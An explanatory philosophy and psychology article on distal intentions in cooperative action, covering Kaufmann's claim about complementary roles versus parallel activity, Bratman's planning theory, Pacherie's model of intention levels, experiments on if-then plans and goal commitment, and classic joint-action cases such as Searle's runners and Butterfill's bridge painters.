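# Distal intentions in cooperative action: complementary roles and parallel activity

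## What distal intentions, complementary roles and parallel activity are

Philosophers and psychologists usually use the term "joint action" for what people do together as partners, as opposed to individual actions that merely add up. When two friends make dinner together, for example, one cooks the sauce, the other boils the pasta, and each watches the clock so that both are ready at the same time. Two strangers might also use a hostel kitchen at the same time, one cooking a sauce for her own supper and the other boiling pasta for his, while keeping out of each other's way at the stove. The two pairs might make much the same movements, but only the friends are making a meal together.

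Philosophers of action have collected many such pairs. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, describe a flash mob whose members open their newspapers in a café on a pre-arranged cue. A customer outside the mob happens to open hers at the same moment. The members act jointly, while she acts "in parallel with the others but merely individually". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* asks what is left when we subtract what each person did from what they did together.

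Many philosophers explain cooperation by the participants' intentions, and some focus on intentions formed beforehand. Two friends cooking dinner together, for example, may have agreed that morning to have dinner and decided who would cook what. An intention to do something later is called a distal intention. The philosopher Angelica Kaufmann argued in February 2026 that structured cooperation depends on distal intentions because they fit the participants' roles together. Her argument rests on the work of Michael Bratman, who explains intentions by the part they play in planning.

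### Distal and proximal intentions

A distal intention is an intention to do something later. *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) gives the example of intending to go to the pub tomorrow for a pint. A proximal intention is an intention to act at once, such as to leave the office for the pub right now, or to carry on with something, such as watching the rest of a film after thinking of switching it off. The action planned in a distal intention can be soon. Bratman's example in *Two Faces of Intention* is the intention to start a car later the same day, and a cook who means to put the pasta on in ten minutes also has a distal intention.

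Philosophers have used several pairs of names for this distinction, or something close to it. John Searle (1983) wrote of prior intentions and intentions in action, Myles Brand (1984) of prospective and immediate intentions, Bratman (1987) of future-directed and present-directed intentions, and Alfred Mele (1992) of distal and proximal ones.

*Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (Brozzo, 2021) sets out the widely held view that intending to do something, unlike wanting to do it, involves having settled on doing it. A traveller can rationally want both to catch the 3:10 bus and to dawdle until 3:15, but would be making a mistake to intend both, knowing that they conflict. Intentions should be consistent with one another and with what the person believes, which is much of what makes them useful for planning. Bratman calls the state of being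 settled on a plan, usually with details still open, a plan-state, and he treats intentions as elements of such plans.

Brozzo lists three planning functions that Bratman gives to intentions. They end deliberation, lead to further intentions about means, and support coordination with the person's other plans and with other people's plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, assign all three to distal intentions in particular. On the usual account, proximal intentions have the executive functions of starting the action and sustaining it until it is complete. The important function for cooperation is coordination with other people. One friend can plan around the other's decision to make the sauce, but not around a mere desire to make it.

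Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Brozzo argues that there is only one kind of intention, at work at different times. If I intend to raise my arm in ten minutes and keep track of the time, that same intention becomes an intention to raise it now, and no new intention is needed to start the movement. Planning also continues after the action starts. A swimmer halfway across the English Channel, for example, may find the breaststroke too tiring and reconsider how to go on. Mylopoulos and Pacherie keep separate levels of intention, but they also hold that the distal intention stays at work during the action, where it serves to check that the action still fits the person's reasons for undertaking it. On either view, we can still ask whether anyone had settled on a particular action in advance, which is all that Kaufmann's claim requires of the distinction.

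People also do many things on purpose without deciding on them in advance. Proust (2012), in *Action*, notes that Searle's theory counts actions without a prior intention as intentional. Researchers disagree about whether such actions need at least a proximal intention. Mele and colleagues gave 197 people short scenarios and asked them to rate statements about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one scenario, a driver slams on the brakes when a dog darts in front of her car, and her lunch slides off the seat. Participants largely agreed that she intended to brake (an average of 5.94) and that she braked intentionally (6.32), but rated the same statements about the lunch much lower (1.50 and 1.60). Mele and colleagues read the results as evidence that people ordinarily expect an intention wherever there is an intentional action, however little thought went into it. A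 survey of how people use these words cannot establish what causes the driver's foot to move, and Herdova (2024), in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, continues to argue for a narrower role for proximal intentions. But nobody in this debate supposes that the driver had planned to brake. If a single person can act intentionally without a distal intention, the claim that people who cooperate need one is substantial.

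### Kaufmann's claim in three parts

Kaufmann claims that distal intentions are mental causes of action planning, that structured cooperation requires them, and that they secure complementary roles where there would otherwise be only parallel activity. Complementary roles are different contributions that each need the other to reach the outcome, such as making the sauce and cooking the pasta for a meal. In parallel activity, several individuals pursue the same or similar goals at the same time, each on their own account. A case that supports one of Kaufmann's three claims may have no bearing on the others.

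The causal part is about what happens in a planner's mind. One of the friends intends to make a sauce this evening, so she checks the cupboard at lunchtime and buys tomatoes on the way home. If her intention is a cause of this planning, then without it she would, other things being equal, have walked past the shop. An intention could play this causal role even in someone who always eats alone.

It also commits Kaufmann to the claim that distal intentions produce cooperative activities, which one could leave open. Butterfill and Sinigaglia separate the question of what distinguishes acting jointly from the question of which mental states cause the actions of people who act jointly. Most philosophers have answered the first by answering the second, and they disagree widely about which states these are. Searle proposed a special attitude of "we-intending", others a plural subject that does the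 intending, and Bratman a set of ordinary individual intentions connected in the right way. Butterfill and Sinigaglia think we can say what acting jointly is without choosing among these causes. Someone who follows them could agree with Kaufmann about which activities are cooperative and still doubt that distal intentions produce them.

A stronger claim is that structured cooperation requires distal intentions, meaning that it never occurs without them. One clear case of structured cooperation that nobody had planned would refute this claim, however many planned dinners fit it. The claim is about the world if an observer could identify structure without knowing about any plan, for instance by seeing that each participant's contribution depends on the other's and changes when the other's does. If "structured" simply meant "planned in advance", the claim would be true by definition. The claim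 also leaves open whose intention is required. One friend might plan the whole dinner and tell the other what to do on arrival, so that only one of the cooks had a distal intention beforehand.

The claim about roles is that people's contributions complement each other when they have distal intentions, whereas without those intentions people just do similar things near one another. A case with both a plan and a division of labour isn't enough to test this, since the two might have separate origins. Labour can also be divided by habit or by the work itself, as when there is room for only one person at the stove.

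### A shared plan and different roles

Kaufmann's contrast between complementary roles and parallel activity combines the question of whether the participants share a plan with the question of whether their roles differ. In Bratman's account, sharing a plan requires connected intentions, each partly about the other person's intentions. For sorting everyday cases, it is enough to ask whether the participants are settled on doing the activity together. The two questions can have different answers, so there are four kinds of case.

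| | Roles differ | Roles are the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The participants share a plan** | One friend cooks the sauce and the other the pasta | Two friends push a car that will not start |
| **The participants share no plan** | A farmer and a baker who never meet contribute to one loaf | Two strangers jog in the same park |

Kaufmann's contrast fits the friends at the stove and the strangers in the park most easily. Both answers change between these two cases, so comparing them cannot show which change matters. In the cases of the car and the loaf, one answer changes without the other.

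Two friends who push a car together have a shared plan and matching roles, meaning that each makes the same contribution to the joint action. Members of the flash mob also have matching roles, since they all open newspapers. *The Joint Simon task is not joint for capuchin monkeys* (Martínez, Babb and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who carry a heavy box, holding it and moving in the same direction at the same time. The paper distinguishes such tasks from those with complementary roles because the two may make different demands on the mind. Picturing a partner's action along with one's own may help coordination when the actions are identical, but it can interfere when they differ. Researchers who study cooperation in apes also allow for both kinds of role. According to the review *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, partners in a joint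 task may perform "identical or different roles".

Matching roles can still depend on each other. If the car is too heavy for one person, each friend's push is useless without the other's, just as the sauce is of little use without the pasta. Matching and complementary roles differ in what happens when both partners take the same part. Two people pushing will move the car, but two people making sauce will not produce a plate of pasta. A small change can turn matching roles into complementary ones, as when one of the friends gets into the driver's seat to steer, even though the plan to get the car started stays the same.

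The farmer and the baker have different roles and no shared plan. The farmer sows wheat in autumn to sell it the next summer, and the baker orders flour for the coming week. Both have distal intentions, and the loaf needs the work of both. But neither has any intention about the other, and either could be replaced by a stranger without the other noticing. Trade connects their work, with a mill buying the wheat and selling the flour. Complementary roles can therefore exist without a shared plan, at least if they require only that the contributions differ and need each other. A defender of Kaufmann's claim might reply that it concerns only partners who deal with each other, so the loaf is not cooperation in the relevant sense. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that something other than the difference in roles marks the friends' dinner as cooperation.

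Two joggers may each have decided last night to run in the park at seven this morning, and still be running separately. A distal intention is one person's state, while a shared plan is a relation between several people's intentions, so showing that each participant has a distal intention does not establish that they share a plan.

Researchers who observe children at play distinguished common plans from roles long before the present debate. *Boys and Girls on the Playground*, a study of sex differences in social development, uses "associative play" for children who follow a common plan without assigning roles, and "cooperative play" for children who divide the labour and mostly take complementary roles. Its coding scheme has no category for children whose different contributions add up to something none of them planned, perhaps because playground observers rarely need one.

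### Three uses of "parallel"

The word "parallel" has three technical uses in this literature, and in two of them it describes people who are, or may be, cooperating.

The idea of parallel activity comes from the study of children. The American sociologist Mildred Parten watched 42 nursery-school children, from under two to almost five years old, in one-minute observations between October 1926 and June 1927. *Mildred Parten and her Six Stages of Play* (Thomas, 2023) retells the example of the sandbox. In parallel activity, several children fill cups with sand without taking notice of each other, and they come and go as they please. Parten wrote of such a child that "He plays beside rather than with the other children." In what she called organized supplementary play, one child proposes what they should all do, different children take different roles, and the group controls who may join. Between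 these is associative play, in which the children talk about the activity and swap cups, but each does as he or she likes. Kaufmann's contrast resembles the difference between parallel activity and organized supplementary play.

Parallel roles are different from parallel activity. *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) describes joint tasks for small children and an adult partner, some with "parallel (highly similar) roles" and others with complementary ones. In one task with parallel roles, a toy sits inside a 110-centimetre tube with a handle at each end, and the tube opens only if two people pull at the same time. The child and the adult make the same movement, but neither can get the toy alone. The friends who push the car also have parallel roles in this sense, but "matching" is the safer word because it avoids confusion with parallel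 activity.

*Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) contrasts parallel planning, in which each person plans both people's actions, with interconnected planning, in which facts about each person's plans enter into the other's. If we planned a dinner in the interconnected way, I might plan to cook the pasta because you are planning to make the sauce. The website *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science* adds the condition that parallel plans "non-accidentally match". Two friends who have cooked together for years might each plan the whole dinner separately, including who cooks what, and arrive at the same plan because they know the same kitchen and habits. Each person can plan both parts whether the parts are the same or different. The strangers in the hostel each plan only their own supper, so they are cooking in parallel but not planning in parallel in this sense.

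## A trip planned a month ahead: what one person's distal intention does

Bratman explains cooperation using the same kind of plans that people make on their own, so his theory starts with one person. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. Once the traveller has settled on going, he needs a way to get there, so he looks up flights and buys a ticket. The plan also rules out options that conflict with it, so he can stop thinking about a tempting, cheap flight to Paris in the same week.

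Much of the plan stays open. He doesn't have to decide yet how to get from the airport to his sister's house, because he can trust himself to work that out in time. Bratman argues that people's plans are usually partial like this because people have limited mental resources for working out details in advance, and because they often know too little for it to be worth the effort. A month ahead, the traveller may not know whether his sister will be free to pick him up.

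Bratman holds that anyone with such a plan is under rational pressure to follow three norms:

- Means-end coherence: a planner should fill in the means to an intended end in good time. The traveller breaks this norm if he still intends to go, knows that he needs a ticket, and lets the last seats sell out without buying one.
- Consistency: a planner should fill in different plans so that, as far as he or she believes, all of them can be carried out together.
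- Stability: a planner should not keep reopening a plan without new information.

A person's intentions should be consistent when taken together. Butterfill (2025) describes this as a norm of "agglomeration", which requires that someone's separate intentions could be combined into a single intention that the person could sensibly have. The traveller could sensibly intend to be in Boston on Saturday, or to run a race at home that day, but not both.

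A stable intention can still be reconsidered. The traveller has a reason to think again if his sister falls ill, but not if he merely remembers how much he likes Paris, because he knew that when he made the plan. According to Pacherie's *Conscious Intentions* (2015), Bratman thinks this resistance to reconsidering is useful because careful thought takes time, and people often have little time when they need to act. If they decide early and then leave the matter alone, they can act on their earlier thinking instead of deliberating again.

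A stable intention is also useful to other people. The sister can take Friday off and make up the spare bed because she can rely on his coming, even though they have no plan together yet.

Settling something early isn't always useful, though. Pacherie recounts an objection by the philosopher David Velleman about a voter who sensibly starts thinking about the candidates some weeks before the election. Marking a ballot takes no preparation, so she seems to gain nothing by deciding before she reaches the booth, and deciding early may make her slow to reconsider. Velleman suggests that early decisions give people self-knowledge and spare them an uncomfortable uncertainty about what they will do. The voter's early decision is still a distal intention that leads to no further planning. If distal intentions cause planning, as Kaufmann claims, they do so when there is something left to plan.

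### Why a desire and a belief are not enough

Before the 1980s, most philosophers explained action with two kinds of mental state, one like belief and one like desire. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), which reviews this history, notes that the same model was common in decision theory and artificial intelligence. On this view, the traveller buys the ticket because he wants to see his sister and believes that flying to Boston is the way to do it.

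But he also wants to see Paris, and believes that another flight would take him there, so he has a desire and a belief in favour of each ticket. According to Bratman, the traveller has settled on one trip, and being settled is a state of its own. A stronger desire to go to Boston may explain why he buys that ticket today, but it doesn't explain why he treats the question as closed next week, when it is raining and Paris appeals to him more. It also doesn't explain why he starts to think about trains from the airport in Boston but not in Paris.

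People who have never read philosophy seem to make a similar distinction. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that people tell intentions from desires by their content, their function in reasoning and the degree of commitment. A person reasons by weighing desires against one another, and forms an intention as a result.

Intentions also differ from desires in how they can be fulfilled. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who intends to poison his uncle and, on his way to buy the poison, accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. His desire for his uncle's death is fulfilled, but his intention to poison him isn't. An intention includes at least part of how the result should come about.

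A defender of the older view could add a further belief, saying that to intend to go to Boston is to believe that one will go, perhaps because of that very belief. Bratman denies that intending requires such a belief. If the traveller has heard that the airline's pilots may strike, he can intend to go without believing that he will. Velleman objects that it is then unclear why he should have to look for means, or keep his other plans consistent with a trip he may never take. Pacherie thinks this worry is exaggerated, since an intention normally supports the belief that one will act, and a person who is unsure can plan for both outcomes, for example by buying a refundable ticket. Her reply works as long as such doubts are exceptions, because nobody could keep track of separate plans for the success and failure of everything they intend.

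### From the plan to the movement

The traveller's plan doesn't specify how his fingers will close around the handle of his suitcase. Pacherie's model, first published between 2006 and 2008, describes how an intention formed weeks ahead can lead to particular movements. It has three levels, called distal, proximal and motor intentions.

| Level | What it represents | What it controls | Example from the trip |
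|---|---|---|---|
| Distal intention | A goal and a plan for reaching it, in concepts and often only in general terms | Whether the action still fits the person's reasons and other plans | To visit his sister in Boston next month |
| Proximal intention | An action in the situation as the person now perceives it | Whether the current step is working in that situation | To go through that gate now |
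| Motor intention | A movement and its immediate goal, in a form that the motor system can use | The precision and smoothness of the movement, mostly automatically | To close the hand around the handle with a certain grip and force |

A person can have several distal intentions at the top level, some more specific than others. Mylopoulos and Pacherie give the example of someone who intends to attend a conference and then forms intentions to arrange travel, book a room and pay the fee. When the time comes to act, a proximal intention takes over the plan and ties it to the situation. The traveller had planned to take a taxi to the airport, and now he intends to get into this taxi. To form that intention, he has to combine his plan with what he sees and what he remembers being able to do. The motor intention then supplies the details of the movement. Because the distal intention remains active,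 the traveller can still switch to the train if the taxi gets stuck in traffic.

Pacherie added the motor level partly because of cases in which an intention causes the right movement in the wrong way. A man intends to go down on his knees to propose marriage. When he sees his beloved, he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement, but the movement wasn't an action. According to the model, the case lacks a motor intention between the plan and the movement.

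Independent evidence suggests that the brain represents movements before people make them. *Motor Intentions* (Brozzo, 2017) describes a patient, reported in 1917, who had no sensation in one leg. Even blindfolded, he could bend the knee to an angle the experimenter asked for, so he can't have been correcting the movement by feel or sight. Musicians can alternate their fingers at up to 16 strokes a second, which is too fast for sensations from one stroke to guide the next.

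Brozzo doubts that all of these motor representations belong to intentions. An intention should be open to reason, so the person must be able to become conscious of it and connect it with other attitudes. Some details of movement don't seem to meet this condition. In a 1991 experiment, people reached for a target that suddenly moved. They corrected their reach easily but didn't notice the target's movement until almost half a second after it happened. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that people have only partial access to motor intentions. They reply that the higher levels limit which motor intentions a person forms and detect discrepancies during the action, so the movements normally stay consistent with the plan. Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "intention", and the traveller's plan works the same way whatever we call the lowest level.

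Mylopoulos and Pacherie revised the model in 2019. One change concerns how much the motor system can draw on what a person knows. An influential theory of vision had held that the visual processing that guides movement has almost no access to knowledge about objects, which made it hard to explain how a plan could shape a person's grip. Later experiments weakened that theory. In one, people reached for matchboxes of two familiar British brands, one of which normally comes in a larger box. They opened their hands wider for a shrunken copy of the larger brand's box than for a normal box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size.

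In the 2019 paper, Mylopoulos and Pacherie also argue that a higher intention doesn't determine the content of a lower one. If someone intends to pick up a cup, the intention doesn't specify the angle of the hand or the force of the grip, which depend on the cup's size, shape and position. The intention makes some movements more likely than others, probably by directing attention to the relevant objects.

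The remaining problem is how a plan framed in concepts can guide a motor system that doesn't use them. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia suggest that an intention can point to a motor representation, much as someone can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the person still has to select the right line. Their own solution relies on practice. A figure skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow looks like, but only someone who can do the jump has a concept of it that can set off the right movements. That concept is linked to a motor schema, an outline of the movement whose details are filled in on each occasion. Joshua Shepherd proposes instead that some intentions have both conceptual and motor content, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie leave the matter open.

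If a distal intention only makes some movements more likely, a shared plan would also leave much unsettled. Two people may plan to carry a table together without planning which way each will turn at the door, and they may need to represent each other's movements as well as their own.

In the model, distal intentions also have conceptual content. Mylopoulos and Pacherie argue that they must, since a person can keep intentions consistent with beliefs and desires only if all of them are built from the same concepts. In *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, Kaufmann (2026) proposes instead that animals without language can have distal intentions whose content is not conceptual, as long as they can tell situations apart, compare options and combine the steps of a plan. If Mylopoulos and Pacherie are right, evidence that an animal forms distal intentions would also be evidence that it has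 concepts.

### A cause of planning or a part of the plan

Kaufmann calls distal intentions "mental causal antecedents of action planning" and says they are what Bratman calls plan-states. But Bratman describes intentions as "elements in this planning system". It may seem that an intention can't be both a cause of planning and a part of the plan.

The traveller's intention to visit his sister can be both part of his plan and a cause of his planning, because a plan is a state he is in and planning is something he does over several weeks. On 1 May, his plan consists of little more than the intention to visit her in June. Because he has that intention, he compares flights on 3 May and decides to take the one on Friday morning. His plan now includes both the original intention and the intention to take that flight, and the second leads him to ask for Friday off.

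Work by both philosophers supports this reading. Bratman (1987) described intentions and plans as inputs into further practical reasoning. In *Animal Mental Action*, Kaufmann (2015) treated planning as a mental action that an intention can cause, much as an intention to stand up can cause someone to stand up.

A distal intention can cause someone to plan how to do something, but it can't cause the earlier deliberation about whether to do it. The traveller may have spent April wondering whether to visit his sister or go to Paris. Many people would call that planning too, but it can't have been caused by an intention he didn't yet have.

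We also can't learn from Bratman's norms what anyone's intentions cause. The norm of means-end coherence applies to a traveller who forgets to buy a ticket just as it does to one who bought a ticket on the first day. The forgetful traveller is open to criticism because he intended to go and did nothing about it. Bratman believes that people's plans normally shape their later thinking, but we need evidence about people to know whether he is right. Observing that intentions predict behaviour isn't enough, since a strong desire to see his sister could produce both the traveller's intention and his search for flights.

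### Experiments on if-then plans

Psychologists can get around this problem by asking only some people to form a particular intention, as Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues have done with if-then plans. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish a goal intention, which specifies only what a person wants to achieve, from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how the person will act. The traveller has a goal intention to visit his sister. He has an implementation intention if he also decides, "If I sit down at my desk on Monday evening, then I will book the flight."

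In one early study, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked people in early December to list projects they wanted to finish over the Christmas holiday. Four weeks after the holiday, they checked whether the projects were done. According to *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), people told to make more detailed plans finished more of their projects.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 such tests, with over 8,000 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.65. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means the average person with an if-then plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

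If-then plans do seem to help, but more recent estimates of their effect are much lower than the 2006 figure. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests in 2024. The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*, an online summary of this research, gives an average effect of d = 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. An effect of 0.27 puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of people without a plan. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average. One method of correcting for this barely changed the overall estimate (0.35), while another reduced it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. The newest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, covers 42 studies with 12,957 children, aged ten or eleven on average, and reports a small-to-medium effect.

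Alfred Mele has used experiments of this kind to argue that distal intentions are causally effective. Random assignment gives his argument strong but limited support. When people are randomly assigned to form if-then plans or not, the two groups should not differ beforehand in how much they want to reach the goal. If the planners then do better, a common cause such as a strong desire can't explain the difference. In the 2024 analysis, the effects were also larger among people who were highly motivated to pursue the goal, as we would expect if such plans work by helping people do what they already intend to do.

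However, people in both groups usually have a distal intention. Someone in the comparison group also intends to finish a Christmas project, but has not decided when and where to work on it. The experiments show that a detailed distal intention has more effect than a vague one. They don't compare people who have settled on a goal with people who merely want to reach it, which is the difference that matters most to Bratman.

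The researchers also control the instructions, not the intention. Having to write down when and where to do something may help people remember it, which could account for part of the effect. Gollwitzer thinks an if-then plan links a situation to a response, so that the situation later triggers the response automatically. On that account, the intention matters when the person forms the link, and little further thought is needed. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that such plans can also misfire. The expected situation may never arise, or it may trigger the action when something else has made it a bad idea.

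Most importantly, Kaufmann's claim is about planning, but these experiments usually measure whether people reach the goal. An if-then plan is already a result of planning, so its effects are better evidence of how plans lead to actions than of how intentions lead to plans. A more direct test would be to take people equally keen on two trips, ask half to settle on one, and count how many in each group then look up trains or check their calendars without a reminder.

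### Experiments on sticking to a destination

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of intention in situations where a person who had settled on something would behave differently from one who only weighed desires. Participants moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants, in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment. The researchers gave the same task to a computer model without intentions, a Markov decision process, which works out at each step which move gives the highest expected total reward from then on. The model sometimes makes a random mistake, but it is equally likely to take either of two routes of equal value.

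In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, knowing that random drift might push the character off course at any step. In the last round, the program instead waited until a move revealed which restaurant the player was heading for, then pushed the character back so that the other restaurant was closer. Even so, 35 students (70%) went to the original restaurant. The model never did so in 50 simulations. Across all the rounds, players who took longer to reveal their choice were more likely to stick to it.

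These players were more stubborn than Bratman's norm of stability requires. The drift gave them new information, and they had an incentive to finish in few steps, so switching would have been reasonable. The result shows that people resist changing course even when it is to their disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this resistance may save effort and make people more predictable, but the result doesn't show that it is good for them on the whole.

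The second experiment tested whether people give up options on purpose. The character reached a crossroads with two routes of equal length, one leading to a single restaurant and the other leaving both within reach. When the crossroads came after four steps, the 20 participants took the route to a single restaurant about 86% of the time, compared with about 65% after two steps. They had no clear preference when the crossroads came at the start or after one step. In a repeat with people recruited online, participants took the single-restaurant route 64% of the time after four steps but only 34% of the time at the very start, when they preferred to keep both options open. These preferences disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both routes left both restaurants within reach, so the look of the map can't explain them. People seem to need some time to settle on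 a destination, and after that they avoid routes that would keep both options open.

The choices in these two experiments were about a destination the player was already approaching, so the intentions may have been proximal. The last experiment comes closer to a distal intention. Twenty participants collected dots in a game like Pac-Man, with two dots visible at a time. Whenever a player reached one, it disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere. A player who was planning ahead would have settled on the old dot before the new one appeared. When both were equally far away, players chose the old dot somewhat more often, about 57% of the time as estimated by a statistical model. They also set off towards it faster, in 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new one. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, players chose it 17% of the time if it was old, but only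 4% if it was new.

This is some evidence that people settle on a later goal while still pursuing the present one, and that doing so affects their next choice. But the old dot had also been on the screen longer, so players had more time to notice it and see how to get there. That could make them faster and more likely to choose it even if they hadn't settled on a later goal. The effect was also modest, and distance mattered much more.

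A further limit of all these experiments is that the researchers didn't control whether anyone formed an intention, but inferred it from the players' moves. The comparison shows that people don't behave like a model that counts only rewards and steps. But a model that was also penalized slightly for every change of destination would stick to its goal too, and we might not want to say that it had an intention.

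Cheng and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that people stay with a plan to save the mental effort of making a new one. This could account for the students who kept going to the original restaurant, but they doubt it is the full explanation, because planning a route across an empty grid takes hardly any effort. They also cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which adults and children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Both groups tended to stay with their first choice even when it turned out to demand more of them than the alternative, although switching would have taken almost no thought. Saving effort explains the crossroads less well, since comparing the two routes also takes effort. It also can't easily explain why people who had just started preferred to keep both restaurants within reach.

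They suggest that people learn to commit themselves because others need to know what they will do, and then keep the habit when they are alone. To see how easily an observer could tell where a player was going, they used a program that estimates from a character's path which restaurant it is heading for. The program starts with a probability for each restaurant and updates it after every move, depending on how likely that move would be if the restaurant were the goal. It identified the destinations of human players sooner than those of the reward-maximising model.

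In a later study, *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues ran three experiments and found stronger commitment when people acted in front of others. Players committed earlier when someone merely watched and later when another person played alongside them. The stronger commitment fits the idea that commitment has a social origin, although people also often try harder when someone is watching. Players who shared the map also tended to choose destinations that didn't conflict, even though the task didn't require them to coordinate. This suggests that people can fit their goals to one another's without having agreed to do anything together.

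## Runners in the rain and strangers painting a bridge: the same goal without a shared plan

The players who shared a map kept out of each other's way without agreeing to do anything together. People can also make the same movements, contribute to a single result or pursue the same goal without acting jointly. To find out what is missing, philosophers compare pairs of cases that are as alike as possible, except that people act jointly in only one of them.

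### The same movements and the same effect

John Searle gave the best-known pair of examples in a 1990 essay, and Ludwig (2007) quotes both in full in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. In the first, people are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to get to the shelter, whatever the others do. In the second, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreographer wants them all to converge on that spot. An onlooker might see the same movements in both cases, but only the dancers are doing something together.

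Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what the people intend. But the movements match only as long as nothing goes wrong. If the rain stopped halfway, the runners might sit down again, while the dancers would carry on to the shelter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may also be premature to look for the difference in people's minds, because some philosophers don't think of an intention as a state of mind that lies behind an action.

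Butterfill uses another pair of cases to show that a common effect isn't enough for joint action either. In one, commuters crowd into an elevator and their combined weight causes it to get stuck. Each was only trying to get to work and may even have tried to keep the others out. In the other, the passengers are a criminal's accomplices posing as commuters, who have agreed to put the elevator out of order during a robbery. Both groups break the elevator, but only the accomplices act jointly.

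Some philosophers think people can do something jointly without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the possible example of severe environmental damage that many people cause as a side effect of their own projects. If these philosophers are right, the commuters would be harder to classify, but they would still differ from the accomplices, who would try again if the elevator kept working.

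### The same goal

The accomplices all aim to break the elevator, and none of the commuters do, which suggests that people act jointly when all their actions aim at a single outcome. Butterfill tests that idea with another pair of cases. In the first, two friends decide to paint a bridge red together and do so in the usual way. In the second, two strangers independently intend to paint the same bridge red. They start at opposite ends, neither expecting help, and the bridge is so large that they don't know about each other until they meet in the middle. The strangers aim at one outcome and achieve it, but they don't act jointly.

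People can end up with a good division of labour by luck. One stranger paints the north half of the bridge and the other paints the south half, as two friends might have arranged. But if one painter gave up after a week, a friend painting the other half would notice and perhaps ask what was wrong, while a stranger would go on painting, unaware that she now had twice as much to do.

The strangers may know about each other and still not be acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) considers two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if their plans are common knowledge, meaning roughly that each knows the other's plan, knows that the other knows, and so on, they could still be making two separate visits.

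Butterfill also considers a stronger condition, which he calls the Simple View. Each person must aim for the two of them to paint the bridge red together, not just for the bridge to be red. Unlike the strangers, the friends meet this condition. But two gangsters who force each other at gunpoint to go for a walk also seem to meet it, and few people would call them partners.

### Walking side by side

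Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, asks what must be added to one person's walk to make it a walk with someone else. Sue Jones is out alone on Horsebarn Road when Jack Smith starts walking about a foot away from her. Both would like this to continue. But Jack suspects that Sue would rather be alone, and Sue thinks Jack is a recluse who is probably hoping she will turn back. They have the same goal, but they are not yet on a walk together.

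Gilbert then supposes that Sue and Jack each know what the other wants, and even that they have said so. She argues that this is still not enough for them to be walking together. If they were, and Jack drew ahead without noticing, Sue would be entitled to rebuke him. But if they merely have the same goal, Jack acts against his own interests by rushing off and doesn't owe it to Sue to slow down. Gilbert explains the entitlement by a "joint commitment", which is still central to her theory in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022).

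*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) describes two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them. All three keep to about the same pace and avoid bumping into one another. Even if each is doing what suits him best given what the others are doing, which game theorists call an equilibrium, and all of this is common knowledge, the stranger still isn't walking with the other two.

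Mutual adjustment is the most demanding of these tests, because the pedestrians' movements depend on each other. If the stranger stopped to tie his shoe, the others would step around him to get on with their own walk, whereas if one of the companions stopped, the other would wait.

Bratman agrees with Gilbert that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are usually ordinary moral obligations, which arise because people have made promises or relied on each other. He imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet after telling each other that neither has any obligation to continue. If one stopped mid-verse, the other might be surprised but would have no grounds for complaint. If Bratman is right that they are singing together, being entitled to rebuke a partner who stops is a common sign of joint action but not a reliable test of it.

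### The business graduates

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried in 1988 to say what each participant in a joint action has in mind. On their analysis, a member of a group has the right kind of intention towards a joint action if she:

- intends to do her part in it,
- believes that the others will do their parts, and
- believes that the members mutually believe that they have the opportunity to carry it out.

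The strangers at the bridge fail this test because neither has any beliefs about the other. Searle answered with a case in which people seem to pass it without acting together. As Tieffenbach (2013) retells it in *Invisible-hand explanations*, some businessmen learned about Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand at business school. They believe they can best help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests, each intends to do so, and they all know this about one another.

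Each graduate therefore intends to do his part in helping humanity, and believes that his classmates will do theirs and that they all see things this way. But once they leave to run their separate businesses, they don't seem to be helping humanity together. Searle thinks the analysis leaves out cooperation.

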